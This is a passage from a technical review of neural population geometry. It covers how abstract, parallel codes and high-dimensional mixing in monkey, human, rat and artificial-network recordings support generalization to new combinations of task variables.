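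The monkeys held down a button and saw one of four familiar images. They had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward, while correct responses to the other two only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct response reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. Each of the two sets of rules was a context. A coloured frame identified the context on a few trials, which Bernardi and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

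After a switch, the monkeys usually responded wrongly to the first image. They then did better than chance on the remaining images, even though they had not yet seen them under the new rules. They seem to have inferred from one changed rule that the others had changed too.

Context, reward value and action are each binary, which gives eight conditions. There are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four, and three of these splits correspond to context, value and action. Another split separates the images into two pairs. For one pair, the correct action is to release in context 1 and hold in context 2. For the other pair it is the reverse, so the pair an image belongs to is an XOR of context and action.

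### One train and test split

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. One analysis used a 900-millisecond window that ended just before the neurons could respond to a new image. During that window, their activity could reflect the current context and the previous trial's reward and action.

An ordinary test trains a context readout on some trials from all eight conditions and tests it on other trials from the same conditions. This measures only the readout's robustness to noise. To measure cross-condition generalization, Bernardi and colleagues left whole conditions out of training. For example, in both contexts they could omit every trial in which the monkey had released the button for a reward. They would then train the readout to distinguish the contexts using rewarded holds, unrewarded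 releases and unrewarded holds, and test it on the rewarded releases. Each context has four conditions, so there are 16 ways to leave out one from each. The score is the average accuracy over all 16, and chance is 50 percent.

Suppose the eight average responses form the corners of a cube, with context, value and action along its three edge directions. The readout learns from three corners of the context 1 face and three of the opposite face. Whichever corner is missing from each face, the plane that best separates the two groups lies midway between the faces, so the missing corners fall on the correct sides.

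The same orderly geometry can produce a lower score when there are fewer conditions. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a square whose sides represent context and value, where the readout is trained on one condition from each context. If those two conditions have the same value, the readout classifies both remaining conditions correctly. If they are at opposite corners, the remaining conditions lie exactly on the boundary, so the readout performs at chance. The average score for context is 75 percent. For the XOR split it is 0, because a readout trained on one side of the square misclassifies both conditions on the other. Scores from studies with different numbers of conditions, or different ways of choosing the training set, are therefore not directly comparable.

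### Measuring whether directions are parallel

The parallelism score measures the geometry without training a readout. For context, it pairs each of the four conditions in context 1 with one in context 2. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average responses to the two conditions in pair i, the direction of the step between them is

vᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The inner product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Four directions give six angles, and the score for a pairing is the average of their cosines. Bernardi and colleagues take the highest score across all 24 possible pairings, so they don't have to assume which conditions correspond. The score is 1 if all four directions are the same, and close to 0 if the conditions lie at random positions in a space with many neurons.

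A high parallelism score usually goes with high cross-condition generalization but does not guarantee it. The score does not measure step length, so the conditions left out of training may be too close together to tell apart reliably. It also does not account for noise, which can tilt the boundary that a readout learns.

### A slightly distorted cube

A perfect cube is good for generalization but limits what a linear readout can do. Of the 35 balanced splits of the cube's eight corners, the readout can implement only seven without error. Three of these divide one face from the opposite face, and the other four divide a corner and its three neighbours from the rest.

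A small distortion removes this limit. Suppose each variable is −1 or 1, so that opposite faces are 2 apart, and each corner moves by 0.5 in its own direction, perpendicular to the cube and to the other displacements. A linear readout can then implement all 35 splits, yet the steps from one context to the other remain nearly parallel, with a score of 0.89. The table shows how two readouts perform with noise of the given standard deviation in every direction. The context readout is tested on a value and action that were absent from its training data.

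| Readout | Distance from threshold | Accuracy with noise of 0.1 | Accuracy with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, in the omitted conditions | 0.98 | nearly 100% | 97% |
| XOR of context and action, trained on all conditions | 0.18 | 96% | 64% |

The long edges of the cube support generalization, and the small displacements of its corners support the other splits. A population can therefore be abstract for several variables and still have high shattering dimensionality if the noise is small compared with the displacements. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern when they placed a cube in a 100-dimensional space and moved its corners at random. Both measures could be close to their maximum when there was little noise, but with more noise, increasing one reduced the other.

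### What the monkeys' neurons encoded

The recordings resembled the distorted cube. The table lists the variables that generalized across conditions. Before the image appears, value and action refer to the previous trial, and afterwards they refer to the current one.

| Area | Neurons | Generalized before the image | Generalized after the image | Shattering dimensionality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
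| Hippocampus | 629 | context, value | context, value, action | 70%, 88% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 414 | context, value, action | value, action | 75%, 89% |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 335 | context, value, action | value, action, context very weakly | 74%, 88% |

Bernardi and colleagues checked that the distortion was real by simulating an undistorted box whose sides they adjusted to match the observed cross-condition generalization. In 100 simulations for each area, the box's shattering dimensionality never reached that of the recordings.

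The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex provides the clearest evidence that a variable can be decodable without generalizing across conditions. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context with about 90 percent accuracy, but cross-condition generalization fell to chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing could explain this drop, since mixing would be useful when the correct action depends on the combination of context and image. The monkeys' decision interval was too short to test this explanation.

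Few neurons specialized in one variable. When Bernardi and colleagues removed the most specialized neurons from the analysis, generalization declined about as much as when they removed the neurons that contributed most to decoding overall. So the abstract geometry did not depend mainly on a small group of specialized neurons.

The evidence linking this geometry to behaviour is weaker. On error trials, cross-condition generalization for context fell by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus, 6.9 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 6.5 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding fell by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points in the same areas, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain and the declines were not significant. Bernardi and colleagues take the lack of a significant decline in ordinary decoding as a sign that the geometry matters for performance, and not just the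 amount of information. However, the prefrontal results in particular are compatible with a similar decline in both measures.

### People who infer a hidden rule

The monkeys had mastered the task before the recordings began. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) studied people who were still learning. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw images, such as a car or a piece of fruit, and pressed a left or right button in response. The correct button and the reward, 5 or 25 cents, depended on a hidden context that sometimes switched.

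*The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account of the study, compares sessions in which patients inferred the new rules with sessions in which they did not. When patients inferred the rules, neurons in the hippocampus came to represent the hidden context, and readouts for the context and the images generalized across conditions. The team did not find these effects in the other areas it recorded, which included the amygdala and the medial frontal cortex.

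This comparison links the geometry to reasoning more directly than the monkeys' errors do, but it doesn't isolate the geometry's effect. In the unsuccessful sessions, the patients' hippocampal neurons apparently lacked a clear code for context in any form. A better test would compare sessions in which context is equally decodable but only some of the codes generalize.

Some patients learned the rules from verbal instructions instead of trial and error. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, a statement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that their hippocampal neurons developed a very similar structure. An abstract geometry can therefore form without long practice. Practice may still explain why the trained monkeys had one in the prefrontal cortex and the patients did not, but so might the placement of the electrodes, which were in different parts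 of the frontal lobe.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao et al., 2026) extends this work to continuous movement. Participants used a joystick in a virtual chase, and their hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the participant, the prey and the predator, as well as gaze direction.

### Mixed neurons in social gaze

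If linear mixing keeps each variable's direction constant, populations with more linearly mixed neurons might generalize better. In *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in monkeys that sat face to face and could look freely. One variable was whether the recorded monkey was looking at its partner's face or at an object. The other was its social state, which Qi and colleagues defined from how often it looked at the face during each 100-second segment.

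In the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus, readouts for both variables generalized. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, only the readout for social state generalized, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, only the readout for what the monkey was looking at did. The amygdala and the cingulate gyrus were also the only areas with more linearly mixed neurons than expected by chance. Removing these neurons worsened generalization for both variables, even when Qi and colleagues compared populations of equal size.

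This supports a role for linearly mixed neurons but does not show that mixing itself is responsible for generalization. A neuron counted as linearly mixed only if it responded detectably to both variables, so removing these neurons also removes a lot of information about both. The other two areas each generalized one variable without relying on these neurons. Slow drift in firing rates over a session could also make a neuron appear to encode social state in the same way for faces and objects, because gaze events in the same segment share a state label.

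Qi and colleagues also report that the four areas kept their conditions separable, but they measured shattering dimensionality as the average accuracy of telling apart each pair of conditions. Conditions arranged in a flat square would score well on that measure, even though that arrangement cannot support XOR. The result therefore does not show that these areas combine abstraction with high dimensionality, which Bernardi and colleagues did find in the areas they studied.

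Their measurements of angles are more informative. The directions for the two variables were almost perpendicular in the amygdala and cingulate gyrus, at 85 and 88 degrees, but 69 degrees apart in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. This overlap can make a readout fail even if both directions stay constant. Suppose the step from object to face has length 1, and the step from low to high social state is at 69 degrees to it. A change of state then shifts the readout for faces by 0.36 times the length of the state step. A threshold halfway between object and face is 0.5 from each, so the readout fails if the state step is longer than about 1.4.

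### Comparing numbers of dots

Specialized neurons can support the same kind of generalization. In Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys saw two displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots and judged whether the numbers matched. A red or blue cue shown afterwards indicated whether to report their judgment by releasing a bar or continuing to hold it.

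Viswanathan and colleagues found that 117 of 691 prefrontal neurons were selective for the decision, "same" or "different", and that 58 percent of these were selective for nothing else tested. By the end of the second display, a linear decoder could identify the decision with almost 100 percent accuracy. The code for the decision did not depend on the numbers involved, and they conclude that this helps decisions generalize to novel number pairs.

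Like the mouse with the two fruits, the monkeys had to judge whether a pair matched, so their brains must have combined the two numbers nonlinearly somewhere. After that step, the answer can have its own direction, which is the same for every pair. Nonlinear mixing and abstraction can therefore be successive steps in one computation.

The code's independence from the motor response is less surprising, because the monkeys could not know which movement to make until the coloured cue appeared. The number pairs are also a limited test of generalization, because three numbers produce only nine ordered pairs and each monkey worked with these numbers for more than 100 sessions.

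In another example, Bausch and colleagues recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients and found separate groups of neurons for items and contexts. If neither group responds to the other group's variable, both variables keep their directions without any mixing.

### New to the decoder, familiar to the animal

In all these tests of cross-condition generalization, the omitted conditions are new only to the decoder. The monkeys in the reversal task had met all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a decoder's generalization is a good guide to what an animal would do in a truly new situation, and consider this reasonable if the situation is not too different from familiar ones. They propose a behavioural test that pairs a new cue with three of the four conditions in a context and checks whether the animal extends it to the fourth without training.

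A successful decoder does not prove that the brain reads the code in the same way. The experimenter chooses the variable, gives the decoder the correct answers and combines neurons from different recording sessions. A monkey could solve the reversal task by memorizing which sequences of trials lead to which responses, without using an explicit code for context, in which case the abstract geometry would be present but unnecessary. To show that the brain uses a direction, researchers would have to alter activity along it and observe the predicted change in behaviour.

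Another limitation is the small number of variables. With three two-valued variables, researchers can test every balanced split, but a language model may represent thousands of features, too many to test in every combination. It is also unclear how an abstract geometry for three variables would change with more variables.

### Predictions for models facing new combinations

A readout should transfer to a new combination if its variable keeps roughly the same direction and the other variables do not push the activity past the threshold. It should matter little whether individual neurons are pure or mixed. High dimensionality does not by itself imply poor generalization, since the distorted cube is high-dimensional and generalizes well.

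A developer could estimate whether a threat detector will transfer to French by measuring the step from harmless to threatening text in English, German and Spanish. The more parallel these steps are, the more likely the detector is to transfer, although French could still differ from the other three. This check is useful because a detector can be highly accurate in every familiar language and still fail to transfer, as the context decoder did in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

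Superposition should cause a different kind of failure, in which overlapping features shift the readout, as social state can shift the readout for faces. In the layer that arranges five features around a circle, the threshold for detecting one feature at a time is about 0.65. If a feature is absent but both of its neighbours are present, its readout is 0.62, so a little noise is enough to cause a false alarm. The parallelism score would not reveal this problem, because in h = Wf a feature has the same direction whatever other features are present, which makes its score 1 by construction. A developer therefore also needs to measure how much the feature directions overlap and how strongly the features are active when they occur together.

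## Macaques learning a new rule

The monkeys in the reversal task had mastered its rules before the recordings began, so the recordings could not show how an abstract geometry develops. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed two macaques for about five weeks, starting with their first session on an unfamiliar rule, in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*.

On each trial, the monkey saw a coloured circle, for example blue or green. Half a second later, a square or a diamond appeared as well. A blue circle with a square or a green circle with a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairings did not, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The shape could be wide or narrow, but its width never affected the reward. In this first experiment, Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions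 into four learning stages.

The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They could end a trial early by looking away, and as they learned, they did this more often when no reward was coming. A change of colour from the previous trial disrupted this behaviour more than a change of shape did. This suggests they used the colour to decide what the shape meant, instead of memorizing each pairing separately.

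### Random mixing and minimal selectivity

Wójcik and colleagues described each neuron by how strongly its firing rate r depended on colour, shape and their XOR:

r = β₁ · colour + β₂ · shape + β₃ · XOR + noise

Each neuron's three coefficients define a point in three-dimensional space. In the random mixing model, the coefficients are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so the neurons form a round cloud. In the minimal selectivity model, β₁ and β₂ are zero, so the neurons lie along the XOR axis.

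Neurons in the minimal model still mix colour and shape nonlinearly, but they are not varied enough for a population to represent colour and shape separately. The table compares what a linear readout can do with a large population of each kind.

| | Random mixing | Minimal selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Different responses to the four colour and shape pairings | 4 | 2 |
| Labelings the readout can implement, out of 16 | 16 | 4 |
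| XOR readout trained on blue, tested on green | chance | correct |
| Colour readout trained on squares, tested on diamonds | chance | always wrong |

In the minimal model, the two rewarded pairings produce the same response, which explains the last row. Blue squares are rewarded, so a colour readout trained on squares learns to classify that response as "blue". Among diamonds, the green ones are rewarded, so the readout gets both colours wrong.

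To compare the recordings with the models, Wójcik and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of the coefficients, which describes the shape of the cloud. They then measured how far the data were from random mixing:

distance = (D(data, random) − D(random, random)) / (D(minimal, random) − D(random, random))

Here D is the average Euclidean distance between two covariance matrices. A value of 0 means the data are as close to a random population as two random populations are to each other, and 1 means the data are as far from a random population as a minimal population is. A second measure gave the distance from the minimal model in the same way. Both models had the same total variance as the data, so stronger responses alone could not change the result.

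Minimal selectivity uses little energy. Wójcik and colleagues showed mathematically that it is the best way to make the XOR decodable while keeping firing rates low. Small artificial networks also converged on it when training penalized high activity, but ended up with randomly mixed selectivity without the penalty. These networks received the XOR as a ready-made input, so they help explain which variables are worth keeping but not how a brain computes the XOR.

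Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, trained recurrent networks that had to compute the rule themselves. With little noise and a low penalty on activity, the networks kept a strong code for width even though width was useless for the task. With moderate levels of both, they represented width only weakly. Both kinds of network performed the task well, so the task doesn't require a compressed code.

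### What the monkeys' neurons stopped encoding

In the first learning stage, linear decoders could identify the colour, shape, width and XOR from the prefrontal activity. By the fourth stage, decoding accuracy had fallen for colour, shape and width but had not changed significantly for the XOR. Average accuracy over all 35 balanced splits of the eight conditions also fell. With a noise-free code that kept only the XOR, linear decoders would average 63 percent: 100 percent on one split, 75 percent on 16 and 50 percent, or chance, on the other 18.

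The average responses also became more concentrated along one direction. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounted for 46.6% of the variance in the first stage and 58.1% in the fourth. Wójcik and colleagues combined wide and narrow shapes for this analysis, which left four conditions and so at most three components. The first component's share would be about 33% if the variance were spread evenly and 100% if only the XOR remained. The population was still far from minimal by this measure, though noise probably exaggerates the gap.

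The neurons' coefficients changed in the same direction. They were statistically indistinguishable from random mixing in the first stage, but in the fourth stage they were further from random mixing and closer to minimal selectivity than chance would explain.

The evidence that the prefrontal cortex drops features during learning is stronger for width, the only feature the monkeys never needed, than for colour and shape. When Stroud and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the sessions using the same 376 neurons, width decoding fell and XOR decoding rose. Colour decoding fell before the shape appeared, but neither colour nor shape decoding changed significantly while the shape was on the screen. The conclusion that the prefrontal cortex drops colour and shape once it has combined them may therefore depend on how one divides the sessions and the trial.

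### New colours under the same rule

In the second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added two colours, pink and khaki, and recorded another 356 neurons. Pink followed the same rule as blue, and khaki the same rule as green. Each pair of colours therefore indicated one context, which determined whether a square or a diamond brought a reward.

Before the shape appeared, the neurons could encode the context, the colour set (old or new) and the interaction between them, but only the context was useful. Over the four stages, decoding fell for the colour set and the interaction but held steady for the context.

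The neurons reached this result less directly than in the first experiment. In the first stage, they responded mainly to the difference between old and new colours, which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as an effect of novelty. Their selectivity resembled random mixing in the second stage, then moved towards the minimal model in the third and fourth. So random mixing can appear during later learning as well as when an animal first meets a task.

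To test whether the two colour sets shared a code, Wójcik and colleagues measured each neuron's preference for blue over green and for pink over khaki. Across neurons, the correlation between these preferences was −0.15 in the first stage, which was not significant, and 0.37 in the fourth. This correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between the two context directions, so it resembles the parallelism score. A correlation of 0.37 implies an angle of 68 degrees, but errors in measuring each neuron's preference pull the correlation towards zero, so the true directions were probably closer to parallel.

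Decoding results support this interpretation. A context decoder trained on one colour set and tested on the other became more accurate with learning, until it did about as well as an ordinary decoder. The ordinary decoder did not improve, so learning changed the geometry of the context code rather than the amount of information about context. The study of epilepsy patients could not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

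The code for shape also became more similar across the two sets, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.48. The XOR code transferred well from the first stage. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that it transferred sooner than the context code because both sets used the same shapes, whereas the context code had to incorporate new colours.

The monkeys also learned faster at first. In their first three sessions with the new colours, they distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials better than in the first three sessions of the original experiment. They may have been reusing what they knew about the rule. However, the context codes were at best weakly aligned at that point, so the alignment seen later probably wasn't the main reason. The shared XOR code could have helped, as could general familiarity with the procedure. Testing the monkeys on new colours that followed an unrelated rule would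 help separate these explanations.

### Reward, passive viewing and electrode depth

In the first experiment, the XOR perfectly predicted the reward. A neuron that signalled only expected reward would therefore look selective for the XOR and respond the same way to new colours as soon as the monkey learned their meaning. This makes the early transfer of the XOR code hard to interpret.

The context results do not have this problem, because the monkeys could not predict the reward until they saw the shape. Wójcik and colleagues also analysed older prefrontal recordings from monkeys that judged whether two shapes matched. Matching is an XOR-type rule, but correct answers earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched. Learning again moved the neurons towards minimal selectivity.

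During passive viewing, the monkeys had no response to prepare, so a code for a planned movement is less likely to explain the results. But they made no choices that could be right or wrong, so it is difficult to show that they used the compressed code. The matching task required a response, but its recordings came only from before and after training.

Electrode depth is another possible confound. The researchers moved the electrodes at least 62.5 micrometres deeper before every session to find new neurons. Over the first monkey's 17 sessions in the first experiment, this adds up to at least a millimetre, so the recordings from early and late learning came from different neurons at different depths. But depth alone is unlikely to explain the results. At the start of the second experiment, when the electrodes were deeper still, the neurons strongly encoded the difference between the colour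 sets, and this code faded with learning.

### Why learning sometimes raises dimensionality

These results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found higher dimensionality when monkeys recalled object sequences correctly than when they made mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Their monkeys saw the complete task from the first session, the rule never changed, and width was always irrelevant. In other studies, monkeys often learn a task in parts or switch between blocks that make different information relevant, so they have a reason to keep information they are not currently using.

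This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training animals on the same task with different schedules. Even without it, the two findings may be compatible because they involve different comparisons. A monkey could discard irrelevant variables over several weeks and still make a mistake on a trial when the remaining nonlinear code is weak.

Results from a similar task suggest that training schedules are not the only factor. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, compared neurons before and after monkeys learned to match either shapes or locations. The recordings came from the same laboratory as the matching data that Wójcik and colleagues used. During the second stimulus, the estimated dimensionality for shapes was 2.72 before training and 2.73 afterwards. For locations, it rose from 5.72 to 10.33,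 and the proportion of nonlinearly mixed neurons rose from 6.2 to 12.3 percent.

Wójcik and colleagues reanalyzed only the shape task, so their results do not rule out expansion in the location task. It is unclear why the location task produced such a different result. The method counts only dimensions that stand out from the noise, so part of the rise could come from stronger responses after training.

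Learning can also create the mixing that a task needs. In the maze study by Kira and colleagues, cells that mixed the remembered colour with the current layout emerged through learning. The comparison mice ran through the same maze and saw the same cues, but did not have to use them to choose a direction.

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, offer a theory of when expansion is useful. They consider a learner that must solve many yes-or-no tasks based on the same underlying variables. If variable i has variance ωᵢ and the learner has seen p examples, the best code gives that variable an amount of neural variance proportional to

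ωᵢ / (2pωᵢ + π Σₖ ωₖ)

Suppose two variables have variances of 4 and 1. In this model, variables that vary more are, on average, more informative about the tasks. With very few examples, the best code gives the first variable four times as much neural variance as the second. After 10 examples the ratio is about 1.5, and after 100 it is nearly 1. The effective number of dimensions rises from about 1.5 to 2 because the learner has enough evidence to use the less informative variable.

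Wakhloo and colleagues then examined recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. In both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, total dimensionality fell during roughly the first four sessions and then rose, but the dimensionality of activity related to position and velocity increased throughout learning. The early fall seems to have come from suppressing activity irrelevant to navigation.

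This distinction can explain much of the disagreement. The monkeys' XOR rule ultimately requires only one yes-or-no variable, so learning has few useful dimensions to add, and suppressing irrelevant activity lowers the total dimensionality. If a task depends on many variables, learning can add useful dimensions while removing useless ones.

Two other studies fit this account. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, found higher dimensionality across blocks in which monkeys learned the values of new object pairs than across blocks in which they learned action values. New objects give the neurons more to represent. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* reports that dimensionality fell between early and late learning in a group of auditory cortex cells, both before and after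 a rule reversal, as the cells' activity became more correlated.

### When an ignored variable becomes important

Random mixing should help when a learner doesn't yet know which variables matter, because the learner can adopt any labeling by changing only the readout. Once the learner knows the rule, a compressed code should work better because it transfers to new examples of the rule and tolerates more noise.

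The compressed code makes a new rule harder to learn. Suppose width begins to predict the reward. If the prefrontal code contains only the XOR, a wide square and a narrow square produce the same response, and a readout of that code will stay at chance however many examples it is trained on. The monkey would have to recover width from visual areas that still encode it.

An experiment with rats suggests that recovery is possible, though it tests a milder version of the problem. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2026), Maor, Atwell and colleagues first rewarded five rats for responding when an odour differed from the previous one. They later changed the rule so that only four of the eight odours led to a reward. During training on the first rule, few neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in learning such rules, distinguished these four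 odours from the other four.

The rats learned the second rule gradually, and their early errors tended to follow the first rule. Their overall accuracy was still similar to that of rats that had learned only the second rule, but they needed more trials to reach the learning criterion in some sessions. The earlier lack of a code for the two groups therefore did not hurt their learning much. But the first rule had already required the rats to tell odours apart, so they had to learn a new grouping, not recover a feature they had lost altogether.

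Keeping the old code seemed to help rats learn a new rule. Rats whose neurons retained more of the code for the first rule learned the second one faster, though this correlation rests on only five animals. In a separate experiment, suppressing the orbitofrontal cortex while rats learned the first rule made them slower to learn the second, but the suppression affected more than the code for the first rule. Neither result suggests that an unused code interferes with new learning.

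A neural network whose weights are fixed after release cannot recover a discarded variable the way an animal might. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect threats regardless of language, and its final layer stops encoding the language. The detector may transfer well to French, but a new readout from that layer will fail if the developer later wants to send each threat to a moderator who speaks the right language. Before release, the developer could check for such losses by training linear readouts for variables that the original task ignored. New readouts should work only for rules whose variables are still decodable in the necessary combinations.

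Superposition represents features in fewer dimensions without discarding them, so a suitable readout can often still recover them. No readout can recover a discarded feature, because its direction in h = Wf has length zero. Two layers with the same low dimensionality could therefore differ greatly in how well they support a new task.

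## People and networks learning several tasks

Researchers can choose the starting weights of an artificial network, which they cannot do with a monkey's synapses, and see which weights lead to a code like the brain's. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) did this in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, using a task that people also learned.

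Thirty-two participants saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, with five levels of each. A blue or orange frame showed which of two gardens the tree was for. Leafiness determined whether a tree would grow in one garden, and branchiness determined this in the other. Participants decided whether to plant each tree and had to discover the rules from the rewards. They practised mainly with one garden at a time. Their accuracy rose from 64 percent in an early test to 88 percent in the brain scanner, where the gardens appeared in random order and participants received no feedback.

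The two rules can interfere with each other. A leafy tree with few branches may suit one garden but not the other, so people have to ignore a feature that mattered on the previous trial.

### Lazy and rich learning

The artificial networks did a simpler version of the task. They received small images of a blurred spot, plus a signal for the context, and had to judge the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Each network had 100 hidden units, each of which output a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum was negative.

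Flesch and colleagues varied the initial size of the random weights leading into the hidden layer. When these weights start large, the hidden units already respond strongly to the inputs, so the network can solve the task mostly by adjusting the readout, and the hidden units stay close to random mixtures. Researchers call this the lazy regime. When the weights start small, they have to grow before the network can do the task, and they grow in directions useful for the task. This is called the rich regime.

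| | Lazy (initial weight scale 3) | Rich (initial weight scale 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code | both positions in both contexts | mainly the relevant position in each context |
| Components that explain 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Learning speed | up to ten times faster | slower |
| Accuracy with noisy inputs | lower | higher |

Flesch and colleagues added the noise only after training, so the networks could not adapt to it. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that random mixing amplifies input noise.

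The regime can be controlled during training as well as through the starting weights. Penalizing large weights pushed networks that began in the lazy regime towards the rich one.

### How mixed units can prevent interference

Up to about 60 percent of the hidden units in the rich networks responded in only one context. A two-unit example shows why this helps. Let x be leafiness and y branchiness, both between −1 and 1. Let A be 1 in the first garden and 0 in the second, and let B be the reverse. The two units are

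u₁ = max(0, x + A − B)

u₂ = max(0, y + B − A)

In the first garden, u₁ is 1 + x and u₂ is 0. In the second, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is 1 + y. The readout u₁ + u₂ − 1 gives leafiness (x) in the first garden and branchiness (y) in the second. Both units are nonlinearly mixed because each responds to its feature in only one garden, yet the irrelevant feature doesn't affect the answer.

When Flesch and colleagues silenced the context-specific units in trained rich networks, accuracy fell to about 70 percent, and the errors came on trials where the two features required different answers. Silencing the other units did not reduce accuracy. In lazy networks, it made little difference which group they silenced.

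Keeping two tasks apart, as this code does, prevents interference but also stops an answer learned in one task from transferring to the other. Suppose a readout for "plant" is trained only on the first garden. It works there for any level of branchiness, but it relies on u₁, which is always 0 in the second garden, so it rejects every tree there.

### What the brain scans showed

To compare people with the networks, Flesch and colleagues measured how much brain activity differed between each pair of conditions. In parts of the prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex, the pattern resembled that of the rich networks, with leafiness and branchiness along perpendicular directions and the irrelevant feature compressed. Activity in early visual cortex mainly followed branchiness in both gardens.

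Participants whose brain activity matched this geometry more closely also followed the two correct rules more closely, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 in the three regions. These correlations are modest and do not show that the geometry improved participants' choices.

The scans also cannot show whether single neurons had mixed selectivity, because each measurement pools many neurons. They do not show that brains start with weak connections, either. Flesch and colleagues treat the networks' starting weights as a way to produce different geometries, not as a model of synapses.

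They originally reported a similar code in one of two macaques from an older experiment, in which the monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of dots. That evidence no longer looks convincing. Flesch, Mante and colleagues (2023), including researchers who had run the experiment, explain in *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* that the direction of motion was correlated with the monkey's eye movement. Neurons that encoded the eye movement could make the motion signal seem to fade when motion was irrelevant, and simulations without any compression gave the same result. The human study avoided this problem because the button for "plant" changed at random between trials.

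### Which regime handles new combinations

Flesch and colleagues left open which regime generalizes better. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, 2025) tested this with small networks that received two angles. The correct answer was the XOR of which half of its circle each angle fell in. They left a square patch of angle pairs out of training. Networks with small starting weights gave the right answers in the patch, but networks with large starting weights did not.

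The rich networks learned to ignore the parts of the input that did not affect the answer. In effect, they computed which half each angle was in and then combined the two results, so they could process a new pair of angles like a familiar one. They still needed nonlinear mixing for the XOR, but they applied it to this simpler description of the input. The lazy networks sent every part of the input through random weights.

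*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that regimes between lazy and rich learning can generalize best, depending on the task. A network may also change regime during training, so its starting weights alone are a poor predictor of how the finished model will behave. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) describes earlier work that interprets grokking as a move from lazy to rich learning. In grokking, a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

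### Many tasks that share the same variables

The number of tasks also matters. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used a network to scramble five continuous variables into a code with about 190 dimensions, where each input activated only about 4 percent of units. Readouts trained on half of the input range performed much worse on the other half.

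A second network received this code and learned several yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of variables with a random flat boundary, so it usually depended on several variables. Johnston and Fusi then trained a linear readout of the network's last hidden layer for a new task on half of the space and tested it on the other half. In a stricter test, the readout estimated the value of a variable.

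When the network trained on one task, its code collapsed onto a line that represented little except the answer. Both kinds of readout began to transfer when it trained on more tasks, and the table shows how many it needed.

| Training tasks | Classification above 90% | Value estimates with r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only part of the space | 14 | 14 |
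| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The tasks have this effect because their answers are related. Let x be the list of K variables and aᵢ the direction that matters for task i. The answer is

yᵢ = sign(aᵢ · x)

Without the sign function, the answers to P tasks would span at most K dimensions, however large P was. The sign function adds some dimensions but preserves most of this structure. Training therefore strengthens a roughly K-dimensional component of the hidden code that serves all the tasks.

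Learning several tasks does not produce a strongly abstract code when the tasks have nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi found this with tasks that divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell a random answer. But when they trained networks on 15 of the original tasks together with 45 grid tasks, the code stayed strongly abstract, with a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks. This resembles the distorted cube that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys.

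When the inputs were most tangled, classification still transferred, but estimates of the variables' values were no better than chance. In another test, the network learned tasks about the position and rotation of chairs in images. For chair types not in the training images, classification transferred well, but value estimates were less reliable.

Johnston and Fusi also predict that if an animal's tasks depend on three of five variables, only those three will have an abstract code. The other two may still be decodable, but their readouts are not expected to transfer.

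### Why confidence reveals the variables

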